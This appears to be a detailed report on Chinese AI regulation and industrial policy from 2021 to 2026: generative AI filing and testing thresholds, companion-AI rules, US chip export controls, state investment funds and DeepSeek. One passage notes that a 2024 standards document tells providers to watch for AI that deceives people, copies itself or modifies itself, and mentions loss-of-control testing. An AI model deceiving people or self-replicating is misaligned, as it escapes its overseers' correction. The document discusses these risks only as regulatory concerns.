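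Applicants must describe their algorithms, data sources, test methods and intended users. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) compares the continuing checks to the regulation of medicines. The comparison is more accurate for the paperwork than for the approval decision, because a state regulator approves medicines, whereas a company's own committee approves most AI projects. An organisation without a capable committee can hire a "service center", which is not allowed to carry out both the first review and the expert review of the same project.

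The expert review also applies to systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. According to CSET's summary of the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the committees' task is to confirm that the technology neither endangers lives nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order".

The system is still new. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the industry ministry began the pilot in provinces that host national zones for applying AI in industry. It lists emotional dependence on AI among the growing risks, and an exit button alone is unlikely to solve that problem. On 19 May, TC260 published ethics guidelines for AI applications. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) describes them as a principle-based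 reference for companies, regulators and testing bodies.

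## Binding rules on algorithms and generative AI, 2021 to 2026

The ethical norms of September 2021 carried no penalties. By then the Cyberspace Administration of China was drafting rules with penalties, covering what AI shows people. These rules made control over AI's effects a legal requirement.

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, trace the rules to two worries in the Party. The first was that apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, used algorithms to choose the news and videos that hundreds of millions of people saw, so personalized feeds could displace the stories that officials wanted at the top. The second worry was that deepfakes could make invented events look real.

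### Recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover programs that generate, recommend, rank, filter or dispatch, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun. Platforms must let users switch off personalized recommendations and must explain the basics of how the system works. They may not charge customers unreasonable prices based on their habits. Article 20, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, protects the pay and rest of workers, such as food couriers, whose jobs an algorithm assigns.

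The same rules tell platforms to spread "positive energy", an official term for uplifting and loyal content. Singer and Sheehan consider that clause too vague to enforce, but note that platforms did add the off switch. The rules also set up a register of algorithms, which gave officials practice in dealing with AI companies and working out what information to ask them for.

Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media, followed in January 2023. They cover generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, services must check users' real identities, for example by phone number or identity card. Services must also label synthetic content. Since September 2025, separate measures have required both a visible label and one in the file's metadata.

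### Services that can shape opinion

The duties to file an algorithm and assess its security apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力). The Cyberspace Administration had used the phrase in its 2018 rules on the security assessment of internet services, which covered forums, microblogs, chat groups, live streams and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people to do something specific.

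Chatbots fit these rules awkwardly because each user gets a private answer. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have come to worry less about chatbots because one bad answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen does not spread like a viral post. Still, companies that open a chatbot to the Chinese public have to file it. This requirement depends on a service's audience, regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

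### How the generative AI measures changed in 2023

The Cyberspace Administration published a draft of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Chinese central government issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July, and it took effect on 15 August. The table compares the two versions.

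| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of products that serve the public | Services to the public in China; research and in-house use exempt |
| Training data | Guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective measures to improve them |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
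| Security assessment | Every service, before launch | Only services able to shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Providers must verify it | No such clause |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report; no deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | No sum; refers to penalties in other laws |

No company could have guaranteed the accuracy the draft required, because a language model produces likely text without any reliable check on whether it is true. Chinese scholars held round tables and published proposed amendments. Companies lobbied quietly, particularly Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft.

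Singer and Sheehan note that this pushback came in a bad year. Growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and American controls on chips threatened to hold Chinese developers back. The National Development and Reform Commission, which is responsible for economic growth, was the second of seven agencies to sign the final measures. Signing order matters in the Chinese bureaucracy, so its position suggests that it had real influence over the measures.

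The political clauses appear in both versions, which require generated content to reflect core socialist values, ban incitement to overthrow the state, and hold the provider responsible as the producer of its model's output. The agencies eased the demands that were technically impossible or expensive but gave up very little control over political speech.

### Taking a chatbot through filing

Suppose a start-up has trained its own model and wants to open a general chatbot to the public.

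1. It works out which route applies. A company that only calls somebody else's filed model, through a software interface, registers with its local internet office. The start-up built its own model, so it needs the full national filing.
2. It files its algorithm with the central regulator. This is separate from the filing of the AI service, so a generative product goes through both, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain.
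3. It tests its training data and its model, or hires a tester.
4. It sends the results to the provincial internet office, along with its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
5. Officials question the model themselves. Singer and Sheehan report that special teams from the Cyberspace Administration looked hardest at politically sensitive questions.
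6. The national regulator puts the service on its public list, and the start-up displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

Ernie Bot opened to everyone on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the measures took effect. Hangzhou-based DeepSeek's chatbot was also on the list by March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

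The start-up needs numerical thresholds for the third step, but the measures don't set any. The standards committee TC260 set them in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A national standard, GB/T 45654, replaced that document in November 2025, keeping the same 31 risks and largely the same thresholds.

| Test | Minimum size | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
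| Each source of training data | A random sample | Reject the source if over 5 per cent is illegal or harmful |
| All training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| All training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of the total | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to a general question bank | 2,000 questions, of which testers use 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
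| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions, of which testers use 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions, of which testers use 300 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

Under the requirement in the last row, a company cannot avoid political trouble by having its model refuse sensitive questions. The questions a model must answer include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A chatbot that deflects every question about Chinese history will fail, so developers have to teach it acceptable answers.

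The standard is formally only a recommendation, but the filing offices work from it, and few start-ups would want to dispute its status with them.

### How many services have passed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table adds earlier totals from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

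| Date | Services filed | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 46 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 67 |

As ABC Color points out, the total counts services rather than models or companies, and one company can file several. It does not show how strict the tests are, because the regulator lists the services that pass but does not publish how many fail or give up. The faster pace could mean easier tests, better-prepared applicants or more chatbots.

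The list shows that filing is separate from control over supply, since a foreign brand can be on the register if its answers are acceptable. Apple's AI service completed filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Companies that skip the process risk punishment. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet office announced penalties for three companies that had put services back online without approval after officials ordered them taken down. Geopolitechs (2025) describes this as the first public case of a Chinese regulator formally penalising domestic firms under the generative AI measures. Offences in the wider campaign included cloning a person's voice without consent, faking pictures of public figures and generating instructions for exposing people's private information. The first phase of a much broader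 national campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

### AI companions

The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions in April 2026, effective 15 July. They apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", such as a virtual friend. The December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI. The final text leaves out everyday tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

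The agencies also dropped a draft rule that required a human to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user spoke of suicide. Article 13 of the final version instead requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This is much cheaper for a service with millions of users who talk to it at all hours, but it weakens what would have been one of the few legal duties in China to put a person in charge of a conversation with a machine.

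Article 14 made protection for children stricter. It bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, requires parental consent for users under 14, and replaces the single minors' mode with versions for different ages. The rules therefore control a psychological effect that has little to do with public opinion. The first companion service appeared in the national filings for September and October 2026.

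### The amended Cybersecurity Law

All these measures are departmental rules and depend on laws for most of their penalties. Since 1 January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic theory and key algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It does not use the word "controllable", and it gives companies no new duties.

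The fines matter more to chatbot companies. The same amendment to the Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for network operators that fail to deal with prohibited content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan. The 2023 measures refer offenders to that law, among others, so chatbot companies face larger potential fines even though the measures themselves did not change.

### The AI law that has not arrived

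In 2025 the State Council dropped the draft AI law from its annual legislative plan and promised instead to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, denied that this was a retreat. She argued in the newspaper Legal Daily that China needed laws on data, algorithms and particular industries as well as a general one, and that other bills had dropped off the annual plans and still become law.

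Officials have since moved closer to her prediction, at least in words. The State Council's plan for 2026 again includes faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised on 3 November to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. It also noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

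Wang's outline covers AI from development to use. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, it includes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under lighter rules, and would require developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. In July he had listed a "secure and controllable" industry among the aims for 2026 to 2030. According to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026), he meant faster legislation, protection against data abuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks, and AI that humans use and control. The phrase, once used for bank computers, here covers both the effects of AI and control over the systems themselves.

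Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and at Zhang's university have already written long model laws, and in April 2026 a group at Nanjing University added a shorter one of 13 pages. It would ban a short list of uses, including large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors, and leave most details to later regulations. According to AI Safety in China, two articles in state media that month argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that the technology was changing too quickly for a rigid one. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law may have slightly strengthened the case for waiting, because the legislature can now point to a provision on AI in existing law.

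### Does control follow confidence?

Singer and Sheehan see a cycle behind these changes. China's leaders loosen control and use AI for growth when they feel behind in technology, and they tighten control when they feel strong. Between 2017 and early 2020 the government invested heavily and regulated little. From 2020 to late 2022, with Chinese companies leading in face recognition and the economy rebounding, officials fined technology companies and wrote the rules on algorithms and synthetic media. ChatGPT then showed that China was behind, and the government eased off until early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model restored its confidence.

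The other driver in their account is the economy, which they argue moved in step with technological confidence until 2025. Their first period fits this poorly, because growth ran at around 6.5 per cent a year while leaders thought China was catching up, which should have pulled policy in two directions. There was also less to regulate then, since few people had encountered a deepfake.

The softened measures of 2023 fit this explanation better. But the Cyberspace Administration wrote its strict draft after ChatGPT appeared, when leaders already had reason to feel behind, and the pressure to loosen it came from scholars, companies and another agency. Leaders' confidence may therefore affect who wins arguments between agencies while hardly changing the Cyberspace Administration's own preferences.

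The period since 2025 is a harder test, because Chinese models became strong while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan expected technological confidence to push towards control but did not predict the outcome. Controls have tightened a good deal. In 2025 the authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some DeepSeek staff reportedly gave up their passports. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. The restrictions would cover a model's core technology if the model was trained on "important data" and either has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. A spokesperson justified the plan by citing the "safety and controllability" of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over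 key tech* (2026).

Other measures of 2026 went the opposite way. The agencies narrowed the companion rules before issuing them, as they had done with the generative AI measures three years earlier. Regulators may ask for too much in first drafts, whatever leaders feel about technology. In November the National Data Administration proposed that companies taking reasonable measures against prohibited output could face reduced liability or none, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), which indicates that the government was not set on tightening across the board.

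Concern about AI's ability to find software weaknesses is also a simpler explanation for the export proposal than confidence. By mid-2026 the strongest models could find these weaknesses quickly enough to worry governments, and in June the United States briefly put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models for that reason. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington research institute that favours tougher policy towards China, links the Chinese discussions to the same concern. A cycle specific to Chinese policy would not explain why both governments turned to similar tools within months of each other.

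On this evidence, the cycle fits 2020 to 2024 well but 2026 only in part. Officials have tightened control over who can obtain the strongest models, while ordinary chatbots go through a more routine approval process.

### Censorship and the testing system

The most common criticism of these rules is that they exist to police political speech. Singer and Sheehan find that the rules focused on the flow of information while Western debate was turning to safety and ethics. Readers can check this criticism against the test bank in TC260's 2024 document, which sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

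| Category | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as stolen trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive uses | 2 | 20 | 40 |

Of the test questions, 1,130 are compulsory and companies choose the other 870. Core socialist values account for 35 per cent of the compulsory questions, though that category also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. But the questions a model must refuse come only from the first two categories, and those carry the stricter threshold of 95 per cent. The critics are right that political content takes priority, but the tests also cover other harms, and the Shanghai cases concerned harms that regulators in most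 countries would recognise.

The more hopeful view is that China could use its existing system for other dangers. Companies already test models against a published standard before launch, officials check the results, and the regulator can keep a service off the market. The 2024 document also tells providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for its use in malware or in biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test questions or pass rate for these risks. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, under the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the state think tank CAICT has added loss of control to its separate safety tests, according to AI Safety in China.

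Adding questions to the present tests would not be enough. A pass rate of 90 per cent may be tolerable when the failures are rude or inaccurate answers, but a model that gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent one time in ten would be disastrous. The tests also judge a model's written answers, while the risks of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) lie in what it does over many steps. TC260's engineers evidently see this gap, as their April 2026 report on agents identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards.

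The harder problem is that the 2023 measures exempt research and in-house use, and require filing only when a company wants to open a service to the public. A laboratory can train a model far stronger than any on the list and use it on its own code for months without filing it. Lobbying by companies and planners' wish for growth helped produce the exemption, which made sense for chatbots because they do little harm to public opinion before release. Wang's proposal to regulate AI from development to use could close the gap, depending on what the law requires of developers before they have a product.

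## Chips, computing power and state investment, 2022 to 2026

A laboratory in China can train a very strong model without filing it, but it needs thousands of advanced chips, the best of which are American designs. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of AI chips above a set performance level and of equipment for making advanced chips. Chinese officials had by then used the phrase "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) for years, and in its 2021 call the science ministry had asked for computing units built on Chinese chips. But before the controls, most laboratories could buy from Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, and had little reason to buy anything else.

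### Four years of American controls

| Date | American measure | Result for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold slower versions, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits | The slower versions needed licences too |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip | Chinese chipmakers lost foreign suppliers of a key part |
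| April 2025 | A licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits | Sales stopped, and Washington let them resume in the summer |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the H200 to approved customers | An older generation became available, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Renting American chips in other countries became harder |

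The last measure closes a gap in the earlier ones, which let a Chinese company rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore and train its model over the internet. According to the Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that limit. Exports of advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, generally need a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, so a shopping app can still rent chips to recommend products.

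Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute has argued for tighter controls, so the estimate warrants some caution.

Frequent changes in US policy may have strengthened China's case for self-reliance as much as the restrictions themselves. Washington stopped sales of the H20 and let them resume within a few months, and no company can sensibly plan a data centre around a chip with such uncertain supply. In January 2025 it also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in the November 2026 rule. One specialist in DigiChina's forum read Xi's call in April 2025 for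 autonomously controllable AI as a direct response to policies like this one. If so, the threat of a rule was enough to prompt the call.

### What the phrase asks for at each layer

Xi's sentence covered hardware and software together. In practice, being autonomously controllable means something different at each layer of an AI system.

| Layer | What China would have to hold | Main foreign dependence | Chinese alternatives |
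|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Design, memory, factories and the machines inside them | Nvidia designs, Taiwanese factories, Dutch and American equipment | Huawei's Ascend, Cambricon |
| Software frameworks | The tools for writing and running models | PyTorch, and Nvidia's CUDA software | Huawei's MindSpore, Baidu's PaddlePaddle |
| Computing clusters | The links that let thousands of chips work as one, on Chinese soil | Nvidia's networking, rented data centres abroad | Huawei's "supernodes" |
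| Models | The trained model and the ability to train the next one | Little directly, but a great deal through the layers below | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others |

China's dependence on CUDA is riskier than its dependence on PyTorch. PyTorch is open source, so a company that has downloaded it can keep using it whatever the American government decides. CUDA belongs to Nvidia and runs properly only on Nvidia's chips. Engineers have spent well over a decade tuning programs for it, and a team that moves to Huawei's chips has to redo much of that work. This makes the chip and framework layers hard to separate, which may explain why the megaproject's calls required support for Chinese frameworks as well as Chinese processors.

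China looks most independent in AI models, which Chinese companies design and own. But if a company trained its model on Blackwell chips in Malaysia, it does not control what it needs to train a better one.

### A Party commission for science

The Party took closer charge of this work in March 2023 by creating the Central Science and Technology Commission, headed by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, to set strategy and decide on the largest projects. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which the State Council had put in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan, became the commission's working office and lost many of its other duties. MIIT took over high-tech zones and the transfer of research to industry, the agriculture ministry rural science, and specialised agencies the selection of individual projects.

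Under the new arrangement, a single commission chooses national priorities. Its choices are harder to follow because it publishes almost nothing about its meetings.

The commission's task is to run what officials call the new nationwide system (新型举国体制). Under the old system, which produced China's atomic bomb and first satellite in the 1960s and 1970s, the state ordered institutes and factories to work on a single goal and was the only customer. Companies can choose which AI chips to buy, so the new system is meant to combine state direction with markets. The state picks a bottleneck, brings together companies, universities and institutes to work on it, pays part of the cost and helps provide the first buyers.

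The American controls of 2022 sped this policy up but did not start it. A Party commission under Xi adopted the opinions on the new system on 6 September 2022, a month before the October rules. The American government had told Nvidia that it would need licences for its best chips only days earlier, too late to have prompted the document. American rules had cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker in 2020, and that probably had more influence.

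Private companies now have a larger formal role in national research. In October 2026 the State Council issued policy opinions that let a company's research project become a national project if it meets strategic needs, and that encourage capable private firms to lead major national tasks, according to World Journal's *扶持民間企業拚AI 中國推「國家專案」* (2026). Universities and government institutes had led almost all the projects in the first AI megaproject call.

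### Announced, committed and spent

Press reports often confuse the target that officials announce, the capital that shareholders commit when they register a fund, and the money spent, which is only what reaches a company or laboratory.

| Source of money | Start | Announced (billion yuan) | Committed (billion yuan) | Known spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, third phase | May 2024 | 344 | 344 | 0.75 in the two deals with a published price, apart from its stake in the AI fund |
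| National AI industry fund | January 2025 | 60.06 | 60.06 | About 5.4 by October 2026 |
| Venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 1,000 | 100 from the central government | First payments in March 2026, sum unpublished |
| Central science budget, 2025 | | About 398 | Does not apply | 387.7 |
| Central science budget, 2026 | | 426.4 | Does not apply | Year not over |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because the AI fund's only outside investor is the third phase of the chip fund, which promised it 60 billion yuan.

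The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known in the industry as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014 and 204 billion in its second in 2019. TechNode (2024) lists 19 shareholders in the third phase, led by the finance ministry with 17.4 per cent. Six state banks promised 114 billion yuan, a third of that phase's total, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). The banks plan to pay within ten years. Some reports described the finance ministry's 60 billion yuan as already paid in, but that figure is its whole commitment.

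The earlier phases put much of their money into factories, while the third concentrates on advanced packaging, equipment, materials and AI processors, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). TrendForce names six companies that the third phase has backed but gives amounts for only two of the deals. The larger, 450 million yuan, went to a company whose machines bond chips into stacks, a step in making high-bandwidth memory. The United States had restricted exports of that memory to China in December 2024.

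Corruption cases since July 2022 have brought down several of the fund's executives, and investors expect the third phase to be more careful as a result. The first two phases are selling shares, which China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026) describes as a sign that a decade of subsidy is ending. That seems too strong, since the third phase has 344 billion yuan to invest, but the sales do suggest that the state no longer wants to support every kind of chip company.

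The industry and finance ministries set up the AI fund for early-stage projects, according to Cao (2025), in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*. The investments that have become public look less early-stage. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计*, from the investment newsletter 战投观察 (2026), lists about 16 found in company registers and news reports. They include 0.8 per cent of iFlytek, which has been listed since 2008, and 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.1 per cent of Kling AI, the short-video company Kuaishou's video business. The fund also led a late funding round for Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot.

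The fund's disclosed investments came to about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9 per cent of the fund, after 21 months. The true figure is higher, since the prices of many deals have not been disclosed. On 19 October 2026 an industry ministry official said the fund had invested in a group of good projects but did not name them or say how much it had paid.

The same newsletter covers an older fund that the Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry founded in 2017. The fund planned to raise 100 billion yuan and has received 30.1 billion. It has backed 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI, including ModelBest, which makes language models. The Cyberspace Administration, which decides whether a chatbot may open to the public, therefore helped found a fund that owns shares in chatbot makers.

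The planning commission and the finance ministry launched a state venture capital fund on 26 December 2025. The central government put in 100 billion yuan and hopes to attract ten times as much, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). The fund covers AI, chips, biotechnology and other fields. It will run for 20 years, and at least 70 per cent of its money should go to young companies. Its central company invests in three regional funds, which invest in more than 600 smaller funds that choose the companies.

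At the launch, officials put each regional fund at over 50 billion yuan. According to 环球网 (2026), the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund had registered only 29.6 billion by then and reached 50 billion on 28 February, when insurers and other financial institutions joined. By mid-March the fund had signed contracts with four smaller funds and one company and made its first payments, according to GMT8 Press' *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds* (2026).

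The science budget is the most certain part of state funding, because the legislature approves it and the finance ministry reports actual spending. China's Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) records central science spending of 387.7 billion yuan in 2025, which was 97.4 per cent of the budgeted amount and 7.1 per cent more than the year before. According to People's Daily's *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (2026), the 2026 budget is 10 per cent higher, with basic research up 16.3 per cent and applied research down 13.3 per cent. Science spending as a whole is therefore shifting towards basic research, whereas the AI megaproject's calls for proposals moved away from theory. The budget has no separate line for AI.

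Finance Minister Lan Fo'an gave a much larger figure for 2026, nearly 1.3 trillion yuan, because he included local governments. He expected this wider total to grow by 7.1 per cent, but in the first half of the year it grew by only 1.3 per cent (刘, 2026, *中央财政把科技作为重点领域予以优先支持 2026年中央本级基础研究预算比上年增长16.3%*). Spending can catch up in the second half, but local budgets are tight. MERICS (2026) doubts that increases on this scale can last, since interest on debt already takes almost a fifth of the central government's own spending.

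Tax relief is larger than any of these funds. The main tax and fee breaks for innovation and manufacturing were worth 1.91 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to *加紧培育壮大新动能 中央本级科技支出预算增长10%* (刘, 2026). Manufacturers outside AI, such as washing machine makers, can also claim some of them, so it is unclear how much of the relief supports AI.

### Buying Chinese

The state also supports Chinese chips by buying them. In December 2023 the finance and industry ministries issued purchasing standards for government computers, operating systems and databases. At the same time two official testing centres published a list of products that had passed a "safe and reliable" (安全可靠) evaluation. All the processors on the list came from Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium. Party and government offices down to township level were to include the "safe and reliable" requirement in their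 tenders, which left Intel and AMD little chance of winning them.

The standard phrase about AI begins with "safe and reliable." In the purchasing list, these words refer to control over supply, and whether a processor qualifies depends largely on who designs it and whether the supplier can keep making it.

Officials then extended the approach to AI chips, mostly through unpublished instructions. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. The Financial Times reported a month later that the industry ministry had put AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon on a list for public buyers. Private companies have more freedom to choose their chips, but they also face official pressure. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether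 the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. The question was reasonable, because American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips, but it also discouraged Chinese companies from buying a chip that Washington had just cleared for export.

Since January 2026, a separate State Council rule has required government buyers to treat a domestic product's bid as 20 per cent cheaper when it competes with a foreign one. Whether a product counts as domestic depends on where it is made, so a foreign firm with a factory in China can benefit. Inclusion on the approved lists depends on who holds the technology, so a foreign firm cannot qualify by moving a factory to China.

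Guaranteed orders give Chinese chipmakers revenue and customers whose engineers find faults in their products. The drawback is that the chipmakers know dissatisfied public buyers cannot switch to foreign chips.

### The computing network

The national computing network is China's attempt to get more out of the chips it has. In February 2022 the government approved the last parts of "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a project with eight hubs and ten groups of data centres. Several hubs are in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap, while most customers are in the east. In December 2023 the planning commission, the new National Data Administration and other bodies set targets for the end of 2025. The hubs were to host over 60 per cent of new computing capacity, and their new data centres were to get over 80 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources. Data was to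 travel between hubs in 20 milliseconds.

The network is meant to let users buy computing power much as they buy electricity, without knowing where it comes from. Tian Feng, a former research head at SenseTime, describes it in Global Times' *China’s computing card market projected to hit 1.44 trillion yuan by 2029* (2026) as the system that connects and distributes computing resources. But chips, unlike units of electricity, are not interchangeable. A program tuned for Nvidia's chips may run badly or not at all on Huawei's. A large training run also has to stay in one place because its chips exchange data constantly, though smaller jobs are easier to move.

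China built computing capacity faster than it was put to use. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built capacity was idle. By 2026 companies were complaining of a shortage. Idle capacity and a shortage could exist together because local governments had built many small centres with mixed equipment, while developers wanted large clusters of good chips.

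### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's success casts doubt on the assumption that the state has to choose which AI companies succeed. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer who had made his money with the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the company in 2023 and paid for it from the fund's profits. It was neither one of the 15 national AI platforms named by the science ministry nor one of the new state laboratories. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and Nvidia then lost $589 billion in market value in one day.

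The state supported DeepSeek indirectly, since the company hired mostly from Chinese universities, which the state funds. But DeepSeek had no national assignment and did not rely on Chinese chips. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* reports that High-Flyer stockpiled Nvidia processors before the controls took effect, for a cluster that DeepSeek later used. China's most admired AI company had therefore failed on the measure of control over supply. DeepSeek is also only one case, and the private laboratories that spent their founders' money and produced nothing are not well known.

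Officials reacted quickly to R1. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day it came out, and a month later he was among the business leaders Xi received in Beijing. The reported travel limits and screening of investors followed in the same year. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Training kept failing, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model.

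In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time. Its founder, Liang, led the round himself, which kept him in control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of the country's most powerful state institutions as well as private technology companies. BGR puts the state's share at 27 per cent, or roughly $4 billion. The national AI fund paid about 980 million yuan for 0.28 per cent of the company, though accounts differ on which round it joined.

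The AI fund's 0.28 per cent stake in DeepSeek makes more sense as a public sign of approval, and as a way for the fund to share in a success it had missed, than as funding or a means of control. DeepSeek didn't need the money, since the October round alone was worth more than the whole fund, and the stake is too small to give the fund a say in decisions. If officials want to influence Liang, they have stronger means through their control over passports, filing and access to chips.

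This pattern goes beyond DeepSeek. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-linked investors supplied over 90 per cent of the committed capital that the data company Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. Chen links the rise to the retreat of Western venture capital and of private Chinese wealth. Founders who, unlike Liang, do not own a hedge fund may find it harder to start a company without state money.

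### What self-reliance costs

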